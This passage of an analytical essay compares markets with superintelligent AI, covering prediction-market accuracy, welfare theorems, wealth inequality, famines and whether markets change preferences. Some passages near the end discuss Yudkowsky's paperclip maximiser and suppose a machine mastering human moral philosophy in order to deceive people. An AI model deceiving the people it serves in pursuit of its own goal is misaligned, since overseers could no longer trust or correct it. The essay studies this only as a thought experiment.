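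Some market errors are regular enough to correct. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices stay too close to 50%. Le modelled the true odds as roughly the market's odds raised to a power, which was 1.83 for political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the result. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, which this correction changes to about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of roughly 83%. A person who knew this one number could have improved on many of the market's political forecasts. Prices on weather contracts, by contrast, were too extreme in the last two days. Perhaps half of the variation Le measured is statistical noise, and traders who read the paper may remove the rest.

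Traders correct an error only if some of them notice it and want to bet against it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve goals they set for themselves, and suggests that a bias can survive when few informed traders bet against it.

Markets look about as good as a panel of experts on economic questions, and occasionally better. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's interest rate forecasts 150 days ahead had almost the same average error as the New York Fed's survey. Kalshi beat the Bloomberg consensus of economists on headline inflation and roughly matched it on unemployment. This is a strong record for a young exchange, but it isn't far better than that of the best human forecasters.

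A prediction market also covers only what people want to bet on. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume.

### Do share prices move too much?

The accuracy of a share price is harder to judge than that of an election contract's price, because a share has no final payout to compare it with. In 1981 the economist Robert Shiller proposed an indirect test. A good forecast should vary less than the thing it forecasts, because it leaves out the surprises. If a share price is a forecast of all the dividends a company will pay, it should vary less than the value of the dividends the company later pays. Shiller found that prices varied far more.

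*Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model* (Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud, 2025) used monthly prices going back to about 1800 to estimate how much more volatile prices are than the underlying value of assets. In its model, some traders buy when a price is below what they think the asset is worth, others follow recent trends, and the rest trade for unrelated reasons. It estimated that stock indices were about four times as volatile as their underlying value. In many markets, the price was more likely to be well above or well below that value than close to it. However, nobody can observe underlying value, and the model infers it from the prices themselves.

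Other evidence supports this. *Market Makers and Risk Aversion* (2026) describes a 1989 study that found no obvious cause for most of the largest daily moves in major share indices. A 2013 follow-up reached similar conclusions.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) shows that prices can swing too much even if every investor is rational and indifferent to risk. The investors in its model have to learn from limited data how dividends depend on a large number of signals, so they inevitably mistake some noise for information.

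In *There Is No Excess Volatility Puzzle* (2024), Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri answer "not necessarily" to Shiller's question of whether share prices move too much. They account for American share prices from 1929 to 2023 using only changes in expected dividends relative to total consumption. Their explanation works if investors receive the right sort of news about dividends and don't discount the future too heavily.

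So the evidence doesn't settle how accurate share prices are, and Yudkowsky was too confident in calling them efficient. He may have meant only that it is hard to profit by predicting them, which could be true even if they are often far from the right level. But Kurth and colleagues also cite evidence that trading on past trends has been profitable in every asset class they discuss.

### Strategy and self-improvement

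Yudkowsky thinks firms choose strategies about as well as they would play Go. A person can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and firms are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

Firms in a market try different strategies, and those with bad ones lose money, but the market itself doesn't choose a strategy. This process can produce excellent results without anyone understanding why a strategy works, but it needs many attempts, and the bad ones have to fail before they do too much damage. When a share price drops after a disastrous merger, we learn that traders disapprove, but not what a better plan would be.

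Markets improve through the same process, as money moves from worse producers and forecasters to better ones. On Kalshi, traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for most of the volume and earned the highest returns. According to Yudkowsky, it is much harder for a firm to improve its own thinking, because nearly all of its intelligence is in human brains that it cannot redesign. Markets have this limit too, since competition can lead firms to promote better analysts or buy faster computers but doesn't give anyone a better brain. An AI, however, might be able to rewrite the program that does its thinking.

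### Does capital want anything?

Some writers think that a market economy has a purpose of its own. The philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism as a process that exists to enlarge itself, writing that "Growth is its essence." In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) try to formalize this kind of idea using the language of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns to act in ways that earn rewards.

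In their model, capital comes in small units, and each unit lets whoever controls it observe and do certain things. The controllers, or "capital agents", can be people, firms, countries or computer programs. Each tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the capital it gains now, r₁ is what it gains in the next period, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later gains count. Capital as a whole is the system these agents make up. Carissimo and Korecki say that something like a will of its own arises in it, and they point out that most people want to protect the environment and avoid war, yet capital goes on growing through pollution and arms sales.

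But the model assumes, rather than derives, that capital agents pursue accumulation. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that a system of such agents tries to increase total capital. Two supermarkets in a price war may each be trying to get richer and end up with less capital between them. A firm in a competitive market may also refuse to pay for basic research that every firm could use, because its rivals would get most of the benefit, whereas an agent that wanted total capital to grow would pay for it.

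Carissimo and Korecki call capital artificially intelligent only to the extent that optimisation drives it, and they concede that people also act on values that can't be reduced to quantities. They add that we can't attribute intent to capital insofar as it works by optimisation.

Yudkowsky doubts that even a single firm has one consistent goal. A manager might turn down a profitable plan because she could personally go to prison for it. A market is even less unified, since every trade has someone on the other side. As Shalizi's remarks about an "implacable drive" suggested, a market is probably better described as having an objective that no one chose. Output and wealth tend to grow because many people find it worthwhile to increase their own share. This growth can be dangerous even if no one intends it, but it differs from an agent noticing an obstacle to its goal and planning a way around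 it.

### The argument from markets to harmless AI

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the comparison in a reassuring direction. It attributes to people who worry about AI the view that AI may threaten human survival because it is superintelligent, may improve itself exponentially, is hard to align, and is a black box whose workings nobody understands. It then argues that markets have all four traits:

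- Markets are superintelligent because people with markets produce far more than the same people would without any organisation.
- They improve themselves exponentially, because world output grows exponentially.
- They are hard to align, as monopolies, externalities (costs that fall on people outside the trade) and unequal information show.
- They are black boxes, because nobody knows everyone who helped to make a pencil.

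Humanity has lived with markets for centuries. The post concludes that the four traits are not enough to make something a threat to human survival.

Taken literally, this conclusion is modest and may well be right, but it doesn't support the title. Smoking isn't sufficient to cause lung cancer, since many smokers never get it, but people still have good reason to fear smoking. The worry stated in the post is that AI *may* be a threat, and a single harmless example can't refute that.

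The traits also come in degrees, and the post requires only a small degree of each. Its test for superintelligence is whether a group produces more than the same people would unorganised, which a shared language would also pass. An economy that grows by 3% a year grows exponentially, but it takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligent machine might do things no corporation can, such as think much faster than people, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and find strategies no human has imagined. Corporations also face rivals, governments and a public made up of people who think as fast as they do, while a machine with a large enough lead might face no equals.

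Humanity's survival through centuries of markets is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, even for markets themselves. If markets had a one in five chance of destroying humanity in any given century, humanity would still have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries. Yudkowsky calls the step from familiar things to new ones "precedented therefore harmless" and considers it a fallacy. He is just as critical of people who call corporations the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or sufficiently unlikely.

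Markets haven't wiped us out partly because they consist of people. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous machine is one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would turn everyone into paperclips to make more. He points out that even a tobacco company employs people who might object to that. A market that killed everyone would also have no buyers or sellers left. But this safeguard works only against disasters that would harm the people in the market. A factory's owners, staff and customers can all benefit from poisoning a river if none of them drinks from it.

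## Whose goals does a market serve?

People who live downstream of a polluting factory take no part in its trades, so its prices don't reflect the harm they suffer. Buyers influence prices, but richer buyers can influence them far more, because wants affect prices only when backed by money. What a competitive market maximises therefore depends on who owns what, and economists can describe it quite precisely.

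### Efficient, but for whom?

The first welfare theorem is that a competitive market in equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. It assumes that no trade affects outsiders, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, people can trade everything they care about, and nobody is big enough to move a price alone.

To prove this, suppose someone proposes sharing everything out differently, so that Maria is better off and nobody is worse off. At market prices, Maria's new share must cost more than her budget, since otherwise she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as what they have now. If it cost less, they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. So the new shares together cost more than everything in the economy. But firms are already making as much profit as they can, so they can't produce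 goods worth more at those prices, and the proposal is impossible.

A competitive market therefore wastes no possible mutual gain. But the proof holds whatever the size of Maria's budget. Suppose one family owns all the land and everyone else has barely enough to live on. The outcome is still efficient if any help for the others would make the family worse off. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an economy can be efficient in this sense and "still be perfectly disgusting".

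According to the second welfare theorem, roughly the converse of the first, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right possessions. This requires some further assumptions, mainly diminishing returns in consumption and production. Depending on who owns what at the start, the outcome could be near equality or a single very rich family. Trading can't determine that starting point, because it begins only after people own things.

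### The weights behind the prices

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed how strongly ownership affects the result. He used utility, a number that measures how well off someone is by their own lights. A person's marginal utility of income, written λ, is the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises

u₁/λ₁ + u₂/λ₂ + … + uₙ/λₙ

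where u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) points out that if everyone has the same utility function, with diminishing returns, rich people get larger weights. An extra dollar does little for them, so λ is small and 1/λ is large.

Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of yearly spending. For someone who spends $10,000 a year, an extra dollar adds about 1/10,000 to utility, so the weight is the inverse, 10,000. For someone who spends $100,000, the weight is 100,000. A 1% rise in spending adds the same utility for both people, but after weighting it counts ten times as much for the richer person.

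The reason is that people buy bread until another loaf is worth no more to them than anything else they could buy with the money. At that point, the utility of the last loaf equals their λ times the price. Dividing by λ leaves the price, which is the same for everyone. So the last loaf in a mansion adds as much to the weighted total as the last loaf in a hostel, and moving it from one to the other wouldn't raise that total.

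Nobody chooses these weights, and an economist can't calculate them without first working out the equilibrium. They also depend on the units of utility, since doubling the numbers we assign to someone's utility halves their weight. To conclude from Negishi's theorem that the rich count for more, we therefore also have to assume that similar goods benefit people by similar amounts, which seems reasonable for bread and shelter.

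The weighted sum can also fail to find efficient outcomes when utility has increasing returns. *Yquilibrium* (2023) gives an example and proves a related theorem in which the same weights identify the equilibrium prices.

In a simpler case, the weights are just budgets. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) describes the usual setting, called a Fisher market. Each buyer has a fixed sum of money, and the goods are divisible and in fixed supply. Utility is linear, so twice as much of something is exactly twice as good. At equilibrium prices, each buyer gets the best bundle they can afford and every good with a positive price sells out.

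Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that this equilibrium maximises

B₁ ln u₁ + B₂ ln u₂ + … + Bₙ ln uₙ

where B₁ is the first buyer's budget and ln is the natural logarithm. *Matching Markets* (2021) notes that this is the same as maximising a geometric mean of utilities, weighted by budgets, and that the equilibrium prices are unique. Eisenberg later extended the result beyond linear utility. According to *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019), it is enough that scaling up a person's whole bundle scales up their utility in proportion.

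Because of the logarithms, measuring someone's utility in different units only adds a constant to the total, so the units no longer matter. A buyer with $91 has 91 times the weight of a buyer with $1.

### Telescopes and bread

Imagine ten people. One has $91 and wants only telescopes, while the other nine have $1 each and want only bread. There are 100 hours of labour for sale, and an hour makes either one telescope or one loaf.

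The ten people have $100 to spend on 100 hours, so an hour costs $1. The rich man buys 91 telescopes and the others buy a loaf each. Suppose a planner moved one hour from telescopes to bread and gave the extra loaf to one of the other nine. That person would have twice as much bread, and the rich man would still have 90 telescopes. But the Eisenberg-Gale total, which is the market's implicit standard, would fall by about 0.31, since 91 ln(90/91) + ln 2 ≈ −0.31.

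Now suppose that workers become ten times as productive, or that everyone has the same budget:

| Budgets | Output per hour | Telescopes | Loaves | Loaves per bread buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of $91, nine of $1 | 1 | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| One of $91, nine of $1 | 10 | 910 | 90 | 10 |
| Ten of $10 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

With higher productivity, everyone has ten times as much as before, but 91% of the labour still goes into telescopes. A more capable market is better at giving people what they pay for, without changing how much weight each person's goals get. If ownership changes so that budgets are equal, those weights change too, and 90% of the labour goes into bread.

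The bread buyers get ten loaves each under either growth or equality, so someone who cares only about how much bread they have could be equally happy with both. But this requires workers to get better at baking. If they become ten times better only at making telescopes, the rich man gets 910 telescopes and the others still get one loaf each.

More capability can make some people worse off. Suppose the nine eat maize from a field that yields 90 cobs a year, however many hours anyone works on it. Each of them buys ten cobs at 10 cents apiece. Then someone invents an engine that runs on maize, and the rich man spends $9 of his telescope money on maize for fuel. The price doubles to 20 cents, and each of the nine gets five cobs. They have as much money to spend as before, but the engine has given the rich man a reason to buy half the maize.

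The example leaves out where the money comes from and who receives it afterwards. In a real economy, new technology creates some fortunes and destroys others, so greater capability shifts budgets. But it shifts them towards people who own or can do something newly valuable, and they needn't have better goals.

### How unequal are budgets?

The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates of American household wealth going back to 1989 (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports each group's share for the second quarter of 2026. The last column below compares the average household in each group with the average in the bottom half.

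| Households by wealth | Share of wealth | Wealth per household (bottom half = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | about 700 |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 90 |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 16 |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 1 |

The top 1% of US households held 31.7% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. Longer-running academic estimates suggest that their share was last this large in the mid-1940s, according to The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*. The richest 0.1% hold 15% of all household wealth. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts this group at 136,779 households with about $204 million each.

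Worldwide, the richest 10% own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. Fewer than 60,000 people own about three times as much as the poorest half of humanity.

Wealth is a poor measure of who influences bread production, because most people buy bread out of their wages and billionaires don't eat more of it in proportion to their wealth. Spending is a better measure of influence in consumer markets, but estimates of it are much more disputed. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, compares several. In a survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the 10% of households with the highest incomes accounted for 23% of consumer spending in 2024. An experimental government measure that adds items such as employer-paid health insurance gives 25.7% for 2023. The credit-rating firm Moody's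 puts the share at over 45%.

Moody's estimates each income group's spending indirectly, by using data on financial assets to estimate how much the group saves and subtracting that from its disposable income. In an article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished from Bloomberg, the economist Antoine Levy objects that the top 10% probably have only 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits, and that they save more of it than other people do. So their share of spending should be lower still. The official survey probably understates their share, because people with very high incomes are the most reluctant to answer it. Rich people can also borrow against their assets and spend more than their income. Even so, a share of a quarter or a third seems more plausible than nearly half.

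People at the top don't spend much of their income on consumption. Gindelsky and Martin (2024), in *The Polarization of Personal Saving*, made the first complete estimate of how saving is distributed among Americans. In the journal version, the top 1% consume only about a sixth of their income, while the bottom 10% consume more than double theirs. The rich put their savings into shares, land and new companies, so they have more influence over what gets built than over which everyday goods are made. Investors still have to guess what customers will buy, unless they are willing to lose money.

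### Costs that no price includes

The first welfare theorem assumes there are no externalities, but many trades harm outsiders in ways the price doesn't reflect. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, gives the example of a noisy bakery. Its customers may all prefer a quiet town, but each still buys its cheaper bread because one purchase barely affects the noise.

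Suppose the bakery has a thousand customers, and each would pay $50 a year for quiet. Quieter ovens would add $20 a year to each customer's bread bill, so everyone would be $30 better off if they all paid. But a customer who switches to a quiet bakery on her own pays $20 and removes perhaps a thousandth of the noise, which is worth 5 cents to her. Switching alone would leave her worse off, and the same is true for every other customer.

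If the bakery has only a few neighbours, it could pay them or give them free bread. If it pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a government can set limits. The essay cites clean air in most rich cities as evidence that this works. Pollution that spreads around the world requires agreement between governments, which is much harder to get. The essay focuses on the risk that AI will kill everyone, and describes it as an even harder externality because the harm would be worldwide and delayed, and people still disagree about whether the risk is real.

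Climate change combines unequal budgets with a worldwide externality. The World Inequality Lab attributes 77% of the emissions from privately owned capital to the richest 10% of people, and 3% to the poorest half. This method assigns a power station's emissions to its shareholders, although the station's customers share some of the responsibility. Less controversially, the people who emit least are generally the most exposed to the damage.

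A carbon tax can put the missing cost into the price, but someone has to decide how much each victim's loss counts. Economists often estimate the right tax with models of the economy and the climate. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* explains that William Nordhaus and Zili Yang gave the regions in such a model Negishi weights, adjusted in each period so that an extra dollar of consumption counted equally everywhere. Without such weights, the model could raise total utility just by moving money from rich regions to poor ones. The weights keep that redistribution out of climate policy, but they also change how the model values harm. With them, if utility is logarithmic, a drought that cuts living standards by 1% counts fifty times as much for a person who spends $50,000 a year as for one who spends $1,000. So a tax can correct the externality and still weight people by their budgets.

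### People who can't bid

People who aren't born yet have no money, but they may still have some influence on today's prices. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. Even if she plans to sell the house this year, she may repair the roof now, because buyers will pay more for a house with a sound roof. The buyers care because they may later sell to someone else, perhaps someone who can't bid yet.

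This works only for things that somebody owns and can sell, which rules out the climate. It also becomes very weak over long periods, because investors discount the future. At an interest rate of 5%, a loss of $1 million a hundred years from now is worth about $7,600 today. The rate depends on how much people now alive want to save and borrow, and people living a century from now cannot influence it.

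Poor people can bid, but sometimes not enough to survive. Suppose each bread buyer in the telescope example needs two loaves to live. The market provides each of them with one, so all nine starve. Moving nine hours of labour from telescopes to bread would save them, but the rich man would have 82 telescopes instead of 91. Because this would make him worse off, the outcome in which they starve is still efficient. The Eisenberg-Gale total doesn't reflect the deaths either, because it treats the second loaf as worth the same as the first.

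Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that real famines can happen in a similar way. He estimated that the Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people, though by his figures the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the price of rice rose much faster than the wages of rural labourers. As with the maize engine, some people's spending raised the price of food for others, and many starved because their earnings no longer bought enough rice.

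Critics such as Peter Bowbrick replied that Sen had relied on bad crop statistics and missed a severe shortage. If they are right, Bengal is a weaker example of famine without scarcity. But a shortage doesn't determine who goes hungry, and rural labourers died in far greater numbers than people with secure jobs in Calcutta.

Sen's account of the 1973 famine in the Ethiopian province of Wollo is more troubling for anyone who relies on prices for information. The harvest failed, and farmers lost their income along with their food. Sen found that food prices in Dessie, the provincial capital, rose very little, and that some food was leaving the province. In Hayek's example, a shortage of tin raises its price. But people in Wollo who had no money couldn't bid up the price of grain, so a merchant elsewhere who watched only prices would have had little reason to send grain there.

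McAllester suggests that market prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income. That would help with hunger, but he points out that the importance of people's needs varies with their health. With the same basic income, a man who needs dialysis would have the same influence on prices as a man who wants a boat.

### The defence from mass demand

The bottom 90% of American households by income account for more than half of consumer spending on any of the estimates above, and about three-quarters on the official ones. A company that wants very large sales usually has to sell to them. Far more factories make shoes, phones and frozen pizza than make yachts. The defence is weaker for poorer households, since the bottom half account for less than 30% of spending in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey.

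Defenders of markets also argue that great fortunes often come from serving ordinary people. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a baker who earns more by making better or cheaper bread, and so also feeds his town. It argues that markets have made most people in developed countries richer than medieval kings. Fortunes also change hands. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that some companies that did very well ten years ago are now struggling, while others have come from nowhere to be among the largest in the economy. The Federal Reserve's figures can't show how many families move in and out of the top 0.1%, because they count whoever is in that group each quarter.

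The sociologist Lane Kenworthy, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks we are likely to make more progress on living standards, health and democracy by pursuing them directly than by reducing inequality. The telescope example partly supports him, since tenfold growth gave the bread buyers as much as equality did. It supports him less on democracy, because a man who can buy 910 telescopes can also spend heavily on political advertising.

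The defence best explains how people get rich, though some fortunes come from inheritance, monopoly or land that happened to become valuable. It explains much less about how rich people use their money. McAllester compares purchases to votes, but a seller can spend the money he receives, while an elected politician can't cast his supporters' ballots again in the next election. A baker who earned his $91 by selling excellent bread can spend all of it on telescopes, and his customers have no more say than if he had inherited it.

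## Can markets change what powerful people want?

The baker who spends his $91 on telescopes may not always want telescopes. So far his wants have affected prices but prices haven't affected his wants, which is how economists usually set up the problem. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) traces this habit to Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to think of men as if they had just sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown. That starting point leaves out where people's wants came from, and Bowles thinks that markets helped to form them. If he is right, it is less impressive that a market gives people what they want, because it may have helped create those wants.

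For Bowles, an institution has changed someone's preferences only if the change helps to explain what they do in other settings, where the original incentives don't apply. For example, a mine owner hasn't changed his goals if he stops dumping waste in a river because his customers threaten to leave, but dumps it at a second mine where nobody checks.

Bowles describes five ways markets could change what people want. Markets affect how people see a choice, whether they do things for a reward or for their own sake, which social norms pay off, what tasks fill the day, and how people learn their values. In one experiment on tasks, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different kinds of work for less than four hours and never mentioned family or way of life, yet people's attitudes to such things shifted. Bowles admits that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. But Kranton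 (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, wrote that the economics profession had almost caught up with him, and that economists could no longer assume preferences are innate.

### Fairness to strangers

Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three games in 15 populations, with 2,148 players in all. They measured each community's reliance on markets by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. That share ranged from 0% among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, to 100% among workers in Accra and residents of Missouri.

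In the simplest game, the Dictator Game, one player decides how to split a day's local wage with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. The third game adds an onlooker who can pay to punish a stingy split.

Where people bought 20 percentage points more of their food, they offered about 2 to 3.4 points more of the money, after the researchers controlled for education, income, wealth, community size and other factors. If the relationship is a straight line, people in a city that buys all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people in a village that buys none. Christians and Muslims also offered 6 to 10 points more than people who followed a tribal religion or none.

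The Dictator Game is the most informative of the three because the recipient cannot retaliate against the player who divides the money. Generosity therefore looks more like a goal than a strategy, though some players may have worried about what the experimenters thought of them.

The study can't show that markets made people fair. Fair people might be better at trading, so markets might spread fastest where people are already fair. Henrich and colleagues think markets and fairness probably influence each other. Fair-minded people might also move to market towns, but *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* cites evidence against this from 57 Ethiopian communities. Customary rights tie people there to their land, and market access is still associated with fairer treatment of strangers.

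The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised a different problem. They found large differences between communities within a single small society. If villages that share a culture differ that much, comparisons of whole peoples might reflect local circumstances. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* that lasting differences between communities fit their theory. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* reports that other studies have mostly found a link between markets and generosity, though the support was weak in one of them.

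### Ten euros or a mouse

The strangers in Henrich's games took part in the split. Trade can also harm someone who takes no part in it, and Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether people mind such harm less when they trade. They offered people money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment, but the experimenters bought and looked after any that a participant saved.

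In one version of Falk and Szech's experiment, a person alone chose between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) reports that 45.9% of the people who chose alone took the money, while 72.2% of sellers in the two-person market would accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

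Breyer and Weimann think the results suggest the opposite. Shoppers in most real markets see a fixed price and decide whether to pay it, as when someone chooses between ordinary chocolate and a more expensive fair-trade bar. So the person who chose alone was in the more typical market. Breyer and Weimann also point out that about the same share of mice died in the two-person market (47.7%) as when people chose alone (45.9%).

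Falk and Szech answered that if 45.9% of people would take 10 euros or less, both members of a random pair would do so only 21.1% of the time, and far fewer mice should therefore have died in the market. But a deal doesn't require both people to accept 10 euros or less. Someone who would take 5 euros can trade with someone who insists on 15. At least one member of a random pair would accept 10 euros or less about 71% of the time. Without knowing how much the others would have demanded, we can say only that between 21% and 71% of the mice would have died if bargaining had no effect on anyone's morals. The actual figure is near the middle of that range.

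Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a simpler explanation for the gap. In Falk and Szech's experiment, people who chose alone did so once, whereas traders played ten rounds and only their lowest price counted. Bartling and colleagues gave students in Zurich a similar choice between taking up to 20 francs and having 60 francs go towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some students bargained and others decided alone, for either one round or ten. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

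| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |

When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no clear difference. Ten rounds did lower moral standards on this measure, partly because they gave each person ten chances to take the money. But the share willing to take it stayed roughly level from one round to the next, so trading doesn't seem to have gradually weakened anyone's morals. Bartling and colleagues conclude that these experiments are no evidence that markets erode morals, though they don't claim that markets never do.

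Other experiments have found some erosion. In Carpenter's *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005), market competition and anonymity each made participants care less about other people. In a much larger test, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned each of 18,123 people to one of the designs. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity.

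On average, competition made behaviour worse by a tiny amount, 0.085 standard deviations. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52% of the time. The effect depended heavily on the design, and the estimates imply that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear effect.

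These results needn't conflict with Henrich's, because an hour of competition is very different from a lifetime of buying food from strangers. The evidence that markets make people fairer is a bit stronger than the evidence that they make people callous, but neither effect looks big enough to make a conqueror peaceful.

### What people can't stop wanting

Markets may also change wants that have little to do with fairness. David Hugh-Jones's *A market is a neural network* describes the market as a device for discovering what people want. Firms try out thousands of products, including flops such as the Segway, and make more of whatever people keep buying. This process doesn't distinguish products that people are glad to have from products they can't put down. Tobacco, opium and sugar all succeeded this way, as the endlessly scrolling screen has more recently. If there is a chemical that nobody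 could stop wanting after one dose, Hugh-Jones expects the market to find it eventually. Governments can ban such a chemical, so his prediction applies to a market without much regulation.

He thinks our desires have stayed the same while our surroundings have changed. People evolved to like sweet food when it was rare, and they like it just as much now that every shop sells it. Markets then find the desires that can be pushed furthest beyond the conditions they evolved in. But a gambler who started playing for money and now plays for the sake of playing has acquired something close to a new final goal. Bowles's broad definition of preferences also includes addictions and compulsions.

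Hugh-Jones thinks this search has mostly been good for people, because for a long time they most wanted food, clothes and shelter. Once those wants are satisfied, firms look for others, and a want that makes someone miserable can be just as profitable as one that makes him happy. This is probably the clearest way markets change final goals, but it gives us no reason to expect the new goals to be better.

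### The people at the top

The participants in these experiments were mostly villagers, students and people who take part in online studies. None were heads of state or billionaires, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over to them.

A shopkeeper who cheats strangers may lose customers, so he benefits from a habit of fairness, but the owner of the only mill in a valley has much less to lose. Bowles notes that some people can make take-it-or-leave-it offers because many others want to deal with them, and he thinks this position affects personality differently from the fear of losing a deal. He adds that in long relationships, such as lifetime employment, one side may be able to shape the other's preferences. The employer is usually more able to do this than the employee.

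Power may also change goals directly. Bowles quotes the psychologist Leon Festinger on a factory worker who becomes a foreman and has to give orders. Giving orders clashes with the opinions he held as a worker, so Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen quickly. If people adjust their values to fit what they do all day, someone who commands others may come to think he ought to command them.

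The Dictator Game provides some evidence that markets can change what powerful people want. One player has complete power over how to split about a day's wage with another, and players from market communities gave more than players from other communities. But the player has power only over that sum, and only for a few minutes.

The process Hugh-Jones describes could affect powerful people more easily than others, because they can afford whatever they can't stop wanting, which for some of them seems to be agreement.

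### Paying for agreement

A boss who sincerely wants the truth can still end up surrounded by people who agree with her. The economist Canice Prendergast explained why in a 1993 paper, *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. If a boss can't check advice against the facts, she may judge it against her own opinion, which gives her subordinates a reason to repeat that opinion.

In a simplified version, a plan is equally likely to succeed or fail. The boss's hunch about it is right 60% of the time, and her adviser's research is right 80% of the time, independently of the hunch. She pays him a bonus if his report matches her hunch. If he doesn't know her hunch, an honest report matches it 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. So the bonus gives him a reason to do the research and report it honestly.

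Once the adviser finds out what his boss thinks, he can earn the bonus every time by agreeing with her. He has no reason to do the research, so she acts on her own hunch, which is right 60% of the time, instead of on advice that would be right 80% of the time. A fixed salary would remove his reason to agree, but also his reason to work hard on the question. In Prendergast's model, the adviser has only a rough idea of the boss's opinion and shades his report towards it. The problem is probably worse for famous people, because when a president announces his views every day, all his advisers know what he thinks.

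Krugman, in *Never Underestimate the Ignorance of the Powerful*, gives two more reasons why powerful people stay badly informed. He argues that success makes people think they know better than experts who aren't rich, and that wealth attracts hangers-on who tell them they are right. This happens even though a billionaire could keep top experts in almost every field on retainer. Krugman once estimated that Elon Musk could afford an intelligence service the size of Britain's MI5. His main examples are Musk and Donald Trump, whom he is plainly attacking, and he says he has met wealthy men who do accept criticism. His account of how powerful people remain ignorant is plausible, but he gives little evidence about how many do.

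Even excellent advice would mostly correct powerful people's beliefs about how to achieve their goals, not the goals themselves. Krugman criticises the idea that tariffs could replace the American income tax, as if the country could go back to the 1890s, when the federal government was tiny by modern standards. A president who accepted this criticism might give up on the tariffs but still look for another way to abolish the tax.

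### Does intelligence improve goals?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a very intelligent mind can have terrible goals, is a good guide to real minds. If it were, he argues, we couldn't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive us, and Aaronson thinks it might use that learning to question its own goal. He also claims that the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate, with exceptions such as the physicist Pascual Jordan.

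If Aaronson is right, it is tempting to infer that a very intelligent market should gradually improve the goals of the people it serves.

One reply to Aaronson is that education works on people who already care about something it can appeal to. A girl who learns that fish feel pain may stop tormenting them because she already dislikes causing pain. Learning this wouldn't by itself stop someone who doesn't mind causing pain. So education could improve most people even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

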